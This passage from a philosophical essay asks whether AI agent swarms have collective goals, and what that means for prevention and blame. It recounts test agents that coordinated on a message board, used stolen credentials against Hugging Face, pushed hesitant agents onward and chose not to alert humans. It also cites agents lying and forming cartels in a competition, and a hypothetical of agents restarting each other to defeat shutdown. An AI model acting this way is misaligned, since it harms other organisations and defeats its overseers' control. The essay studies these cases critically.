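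These words are weak evidence that the group had a goal. Language models learn from human writing, which contains many stories about swarms of machines, so they readily produce such words whether or not the words fit. Agents could also pick them up from the board, where one early question was addressed to the "COLLECTIVE". The founder concluded that the other agents were a collective partly because it mistakenly thought they had all discovered messaging at the same time. It apparently did not realise how far its own message had inspired them.

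The word "we" is no better as evidence, because individual agents used it to refer to themselves. When the agent with the large budget wrote about "our own utility", it meant its own prospects. Agents also did not always count themselves as part of the swarm. One considered keeping a method off the board until it had used the method itself, partly to stop the swarm from using it too.

There was some dissent, but not much. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out, and another kept using stolen credentials but avoided deleting or restarting anything. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none did.

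Yet talk of a collective can change what agents do. One volunteer reasoned, "We should obey collective." Agents with doubts sometimes took them to the board instead of to a person. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the others for consent or a veto. It dropped the idea after a single agent objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). In another case, an agent paused because it thought it should not do unauthorised harm, and a second agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI uses this to illustrate how agents could be manipulated by goals that other agents passed on.

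An agent that believes a collective has a claim on it will behave more like a member of one, so the belief partly makes itself true, as in a bank run. A pragmatic fiction needs a representative, but here any agent could post an order and be taken to speak for the group. A fictionalist can explain all of this by what the members believed. Ignoring the fiction would still be a mistake, because it was part of the reason agents gave up their runs and, in one case, held back.

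### Training to work together

The agents' readiness to cooperate also came from their training. About 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI says it had trained partly to improve persistence and collaboration between agents. OpenAI trains its leading models to split a task among a few helpers, which communicate through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channels, and training then reinforced the habit. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

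OpenAI believes that the habit generalised from training with the official tool, where cooperating helps agents earn reward. This is plausible, but it is the company's interpretation of past records. One could test it directly by training a similar model without the tool and checking whether the habit still appears. It is also unclear how far the training taught agents to share an objective. Cooperating could have earned reward because the agents were rewarded as a team, or because each finished its own part more often with help. And in July the agents had separate tasks, unlike helpers working on one job.

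The training may explain an episode that looks like a group defending itself. On July 6, OpenAI rebuilt the software service that agents had been using to communicate, which erased an earlier message board. Two days later, agents in new runs set up a board, and about five hours after that, an agent that did not know about it set up another. The model carried over to the new runs but the old group did not, so the episode only looks like a group restoring its lost means of communication, as a perturbation test for persistence would require. OpenAI had trained the model while an earlier board was in use.

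### One agent, a useful fiction or many similar members

A realist has better evidence than the agents' vocabulary. The board held a picture of the scorer that hundreds of agents acted on, and projects that outlasted some of the agents working on them. These might meet List and Pettit's conditions. The agents could also correct mistakes, as when one claimed on very little evidence to have found a pattern in some recurring resets and others soon showed it was wrong. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached even with a very long run, though they admit this is hard to judge.

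If the group was an agent, it should have kept its goal when it lost members. Something close to a test of this happened at around 01:30 on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process ended their runs. The eleven agents that the analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack were all gone by early that morning. Activity fell sharply, partly because the attack had turned up little about the scorer. But some agents were still trying to use Hugging Face's systems when the company locked them out on July 13, and by then another agent was coordinating work, mainly against a different target. The group kept going without its leaders, but not in the way a single determined agent would have.

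The sacrifices are ambiguous too. The volunteers chosen had little left to lose, which fits a group goal and self-interest equally well. A group with its own goal would give up its least useful members first, and those members also had the least reason to refuse. The agent that withdrew its own experiment is more informative, because it put its own result first and nothing in the group prevented this.

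Treating the group's goal as a theoretical fiction avoids the question of whether the group was an agent, but an observer still has to choose the right goal. "The swarm wants the answers" would have suggested that the agents would stop once they could calculate any flag. "The swarm wants a high score" would have misled anyone who knew that the scorer required only the flag. "The swarm wants to fool a scorer that it thinks is reading its transcripts" fits much better, because it makes sense of both the rush to Hugging Face and the loss of interest when the attack produced little of use.

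However, that last description comes from hindsight, and the veto of the email does not fit it, since the email might have got the agents what they wanted. For a fair test, someone who knew nothing of the attack could read the records up to July 10, ascribe a goal to the swarm and predict what it would do on July 11. A second forecaster could do the same using only the individual agents' aims. The fiction of a collective goal would be useful if the first forecaster's predictions were more accurate, or as accurate with much less work.

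Much of what the fiction predicts can also be predicted from facts about the individual members. Nearly all of them ran on the same model, most of the tasks they discussed had not been solved by any model, and they shared a belief about the scorer. Fooling the scorer would have helped each of them, so a group mind is not needed to explain why 97 of 100 attackers were interested in it. As in the laboratory experiments, copies of a model also had the same ideas separately. For example, two agents invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and the second apparently had not seen the first's. If this explanation is right, agents with solvable tasks should mostly have stayed away, and the 93% figure suggests that they did.

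Agents that helped others to their own disadvantage are harder to explain this way. One agent noted that its experiment would send information to the board only after its own run had ended, and went ahead. A fictionalist can reply that the agent wanted to help its peers, and that this is still an individual member's goal. The reply is good, but it replaces the explanation that members simply arrived with similar goals and pursued them side by side. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of four patterns behind the incident, so someone who examined an agent only before it found the board could have missed the goals it later acted on.

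Further records could show how much the interaction mattered. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. The investigators collected their main set of transcripts by searching for agents that did, so it contains no comparison group. If agents with the same tasks and budgets attacked Hugging Face without finding the board, similar individual goals would explain much of the attack. OpenAI's report contains a hint of this: an agent in a May training run used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. If the July agents that didn't use the board mostly gave up or cheated in smaller ways, the board made the difference.

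The transcripts could bear on the dispute between realists and fictionalists because they contain both what agents posted and their private written reasoning. Someone could look for decisions that most of the agents involved had privately opposed, and check whether those agents had reported their views honestly. If they had, and the conventions for holds and vetoes still produced the decision they opposed, Moen's concession about honest members would count in favour of a group agent. Written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, but it is better evidence than anyone has about a human committee.

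By contrast, in October 2026 researchers found no real-time coordination in a fleet of agents on Tencent's cloud. Such agents can't veto each other's plans as they go or talk a hesitating member into a sacrifice, so a realist has much less evidence of a collective goal. An observer might still predict such a fleet well by saying that it "wants" something, but the obvious places to look for an explanation would be the members' shared model, their instructions and whoever runs them. The agents could still coordinate more slowly through stored files. On July 19, for example, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier attackers had left behind and used it to regain access to one of OpenAI's own systems.

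## What fictionalism changes for prevention and responsibility

After the July attack, OpenAI could train its models to refuse invitations to break into other companies. It could also change the test by closing the routes the agents used to write to each other and telling them truthfully how the scorer worked. Someone who thinks only the individual agents had goals may expect retraining to matter more than changing the test, because retraining changes the agents themselves.

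### From aligned members to a safe group

The reasoning behind that expectation goes roughly like this:

1. Only the members of a group have goals.
2. So what the group does comes from its members' goals.
3. So if every member is aligned, the group will be safe.

A commenter on the online post *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* comes close to saying this. The commenter writes that each of the Hugging Face attackers cared more about its goal than about the law or the damage. Knowing of no group dynamic behind the attack, the commenter concludes that aligning individual AIs has to come first. Most of the attackers had their own reasons to join, but some took on goals from other agents, so their goals came partly from the group.

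Step 3 would follow if safety composed, meaning that a group is safe whenever all its members are. Not every property composes. For example, a wall of light bricks can be very heavy. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that alignment does not compose, so developers have to establish it again for groups of models, and again when those groups deal with people and institutions. Will Anderson, the Cooperative AI Foundation's research strategist, takes a similar view of safety. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group of agents can fail to accept correction even when each agent accepts it.

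For example, suppose each of the hospital's agents lets the managers switch it off, but also has instructions to restart any other agent that stops working. If the managers switch the agents off one at a time, the first will be running again before they reach the last. The managers can't stop the group, even though no agent has resisted being switched off.

It may also be unclear whom the members should be aligned with. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which AI agents arrange medical aid after an earthquake. One represents a charity that wants aid to go where the need is greatest, two represent governments that put their own citizens first, and one represents a delivery company that wants to keep costs down. All four agents aim to deliver the aid, but making each more faithful to whoever it represents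 could make it harder for them to agree on where to send it.

A defender of step 3 can reply that an agent was never fully aligned if it does harm in a group. The existing studies of AI groups don't rule this out. But if "aligned" means "harmless in any group", developers can't find out whether an agent is aligned by testing it alone, so they would still have to study the group.

### Why a fictionalist can reject the inference

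Moen explains what groups do through their members, but not only through what the members want. In his tenure example, whether two committee members vote honestly depends partly on what they know about the other votes and the procedure. A fictionalist can therefore accept step 1 and reject step 2, because members' behaviour depends on what they know, what they gain and whom they can talk to, as well as on what they want.

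Bariach and Law describe a hundred fishing boats leaving harbour. When a radio message warns of whales, 90 captains turn back, some because they care about whales and others because they fear a fine. The other ten keep fishing and bring home a catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time. A fictionalist can share their worry without supposing that the fleet wants anything. She can also recommend stricter fines, which might make the ten captains turn back without changing what they care about.

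Bariach and Law also turn to Thomas Hobbes, who wanted to end human strife by having people give up some of their freedoms to a sovereign who could keep order, rather than by making individuals better. The view of group agency as a pragmatic fiction also goes back to Hobbes, so changing the conditions under which people interact fits within the fictionalist tradition.

### Two repairs for the same harm

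Suppose two hospital wards, each run by an AI agent, compete for ten scanner appointments a day. The ward with more free beds gets eight and the other gets two. If they tie, each gets five. Each agent wants good care for its own patients. It counts each appointment as one point and subtracts two points for the harm it does if it discharges patients early.

| | B waits until patients are well | B discharges early |
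|---|---|---|
| A waits until patients are well | A 5, B 5 | A 2, B 6 |
| A discharges early | A 6, B 2 | A 3, B 3 |

Each agent scores more by discharging patients early, whatever the other does, so both do this and get 3 points each. They would have got 5 each if both had waited. Neither agent values an empty bed for its own sake, though an observer might say that the hospital's system wants empty beds.

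The hospital could retrain the agents to count the harm as four points instead of two. An agent that discharged early would then get 4 points instead of 5 if the other agent waited, and 1 instead of 2 if it didn't, so both would wait. Or the hospital could leave the agents as they are and share out appointments by the number of patients who need a scan. A ward would then gain nothing by discharging early. A smaller change to the rules would also be enough, such as splitting the appointments six and four instead of eight and two. This resembles one of the remedies that Carichon and colleagues take from social science, narrowing the gap between winners and losers so that there is less to gain by cheating. Their evidence comes from people, so it may not carry over to AI agents.

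Both repairs work here, but they would fail under different conditions. If the hospital doubled the number of appointments and kept the old way of dividing them, the retrained agents would go back to discharging early, because they would gain more from it. Retraining only one agent would also leave its ward with two appointments while the other ward took eight, putting that agent in much the same position as the captains who turned back. Changing the rules would fail if the agents had some other reason to discharge early, such as earlier training that rewarded short stays.

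To find out which repair it needs, the hospital could test the old agents under new rules, and test retrained agents and another supplier's agents under the old rules. If the other supplier's agents also start discharging patients early, and the old agents stop under the new rules, changing the rules is the better repair. If the old agents discharge patients early even when nothing depends on free beds, the hospital should retrain or replace them.

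Evidence from real systems is mixed on whether changing the models is enough. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, using a newer model nearly closed the ethical gap between organisations and single agents in only two of three kinds of task. Anderson reports a case where a change in training seems to have been enough. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents compete to make money, Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8. Changing how agents interact can also fall short, as in Anthropic's pricing experiment, where sellers kept matching each other's prices after they could no longer message each other privately.

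Developers can't always separate the two repairs, because training can involve other agents. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that when OpenAI trains models alongside other agents, it encourages them to achieve objectives together. Anderson expects each way of training agents to work in groups to cause its own problems. Agents trained to cooperate may give up their own task too readily when a group asks, while agents trained to compete may exploit others and become harder to correct. If developers reward each agent for its share of the work, agents may claim credit for what others did. Adding another model to penalise bad behaviour might only teach the agents to hide it.

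### What the published recommendations assume

A fictionalist can accept Anderson's advice on monitoring AI agents and his points about safety testing. He recommends that the models monitoring agents always be different from the agents they watch, and ideally come from a different family of models, because copies of a model tend to go wrong together. If a misleading file persuades one of the hospital's agents to discharge everybody, it might also persuade a monitor built on the same model. He also points out that developers' published safety tests rarely involve groups, and that tests of single agents can't show how a swarm would develop.

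Anderson starts with individual agents even when he makes a claim that sounds more realist, that he expects rogue swarms to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it tries harder to recruit others, and its goal may spread in the process. If developers shut down some swarms and miss others, those with persistent goals are more likely to survive. He admits that the Hugging Face attack is mixed evidence, because the swarm stayed focused on its test. In a footnote, he offers two ways to describe what went wrong: interaction made each agent more misaligned, or the swarm was itself an agent and was less aligned than its members. He does not choose between them, and his recommendations would be the same either way.

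The Australian government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. The report sets out who can act on each risk, which depends on how much common governance the agents have. It explicitly makes no policy recommendations. The hospital examples below are not from that report.

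| Level of governance | Example | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | A hospital runs all the agents itself | The hospital |
| Federated | Several hospitals' agents share a booking platform | The hospitals together, under agreed rules |
| Open | The hospital's agents deal with strangers' agents online | No single organisation |

The repairs available to an organisation depend on who owns and governs the agents. A hospital that shares a platform with other organisations can't retrain their agents, and it can't rewrite the platform's rules alone. On the open internet, it may be able to do little more than make its own agents harder to exploit or keep them offline. These limits would be the same if the agents together had a real goal.

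Reid and colleagues use words like "planning", "pursuing objectives" and "colluding" when an agent produces outputs that we would associate with those activities in a person. They do not mean to imply that the agent has human-like understanding, intent or moral agency. This is more cautious than Moen's fictionalism because it avoids assuming intentions like ours even in single agents.

Bariach and Law want people to invest as seriously in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact as in aligning individual families of models, though they still consider training safe agents essential. They define "unruly swarms" as populations whose interactions produce behaviour that can't be predicted by aligning the agents one at a time. This definition does not mention a goal of the swarm.

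None of these proposals presupposes that groups really have goals. A proposal to bargain with a swarm as a single party might, because the swarm would have to want something and keep its side of the bargain. A proposal to blame the swarm would also presuppose real group goals.

### Whether a swarm can be responsible

List argues, tentatively, that some AI systems might qualify as responsible agents, as he thinks some corporations already do. One of his examples is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. List calls this a responsibility gap, which occurs, roughly, when something we don't hold responsible does harm, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a person who had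 done the same would have been responsible.

Holding the company itself responsible could fill the gap, but List doesn't think that this is reason enough to do it. A hurricane also does damage that nobody is to blame for, and we don't blame the hurricane. He proposes three conditions for being fit to be held responsible:

- Moral agency: an agent can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and respond to those judgements.
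- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- Control: it can choose between its options.

A company might meet these conditions through its ethics committee and its procedures for acting on what the committee decides. The hospital's swarm would need something similar. Even if every agent in it could recognise that a discharge was wrong, the group might have no way to turn those judgements into a decision.

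If fictionalism is right that no group is literally an agent, then no swarm can be a moral agent, so it cannot deserve blame. But the risk to patients does not depend on whether the swarm is an agent.

Even if the swarm is not responsible, its members might be. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, argue that language models are not responsible, but still consider them a risk. In their view, a person whose plan keeps failing can step back, question it and so make it her own, while a language model only continues a story its context has already begun. The July attack seems to offer a counterexample, since one agent decided the activity was malicious and stayed out. Archer and Suhendra could answer that this agent was continuing a familiar story about refusing to do wrong. But if they can explain every refusal this way, it is hard to see what behaviour would count against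 their view.

### Blaming the swarm and blaming the developer

If people blame the swarm, they may pay less attention to the company that built it. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, describes the Hugging Face attackers as a tribe whose members were "becoming conscious of themselves as a community". Morris means this as a warning, not as an excuse for OpenAI, but an account that focuses on the tribe can easily leave out what people did. As Anderson notes, OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems for these tests and used models less inclined to refuse hacking tasks. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* adds that AI companies keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which others examine them.

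Carichon and colleagues worry that responsibility becomes diffuse when many agents contribute to a decision. They recommend ways to trace it, backed by contracts, warranties and penalties. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* likewise argues that people who deploy AI agents, enable their actions or give them resources should remain identifiable and accountable.

A realist can agree with all of this, because a group's responsibility need not replace anyone else's. List himself warns against letting people escape liability because "the algorithm did it". He names three roles in which people can be responsible for what a group or an AI system does. In the hospital, a manager who knowingly runs the agents has an enacting role, the board that approved them has an authorising role, and the supplier that built them has a design role. Blaming the swarm as well would not excuse a supplier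 that had skipped its safety tests, just as blaming a ferry company does not excuse a director who ignored a warning. List also thinks that unpredictable behaviour alone does not absolve manufacturers and operators.

But a court that found against the hospital's swarm would have difficulty penalizing it, because the swarm, unlike a company, owns nothing with which to pay a fine. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. Regulators might also require assets or insurance to cover compensation. Where a system can't be a responsible agent, he suggests that strict liability may be appropriate, so that its owners or operators pay for the harm even if they did nothing wrong. He also discusses a recorder like the ones on aircraft, which would let investigators reconstruct an AI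 system's decisions. For a group, it would have to record the messages between agents as well as what happens inside each one.

A fictionalist can support strict liability, insurance and recorders without accepting that any swarm is an agent, but would still disagree with a realist about blame. Strict liability would compensate the patients even if no human had been careless. In that case, a realist might say that the swarm did wrong, if it met List's conditions. A fictionalist would have to say that nobody did, unless one of the individual agents was responsible.

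Companies could exploit fictionalism. A supplier might argue that each agent behaved acceptably, that there is no group agent, and that the harm was therefore an accident. That argument would protect the supplier as effectively as blaming the swarm. The ferry case shows the danger, because the law's focus on individuals let the company escape liability for its failure.

A fictionalist who blames the company rather than the swarm must explain how a company can be blamed, since it is a group too. On Moen's view, it has no more of a mind of its own than the swarm does. She could say that blaming a company is a pragmatic fiction about the directors and engineers who acted for it, and that the law makes the company pay because this protects people. She could then hold the supplier's engineers responsible for how the agents interact as well as for how each behaves alone.

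How much blame those engineers deserve would depend partly on what they could have foreseen. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* points out that negligence law judges an action by what people could have known at the time. Before July 2026, a developer might have claimed that nobody could expect agents in separate tests to find each other and organise an attack. That excuse is much harder to believe now that OpenAI and the outside investigators have published their findings.
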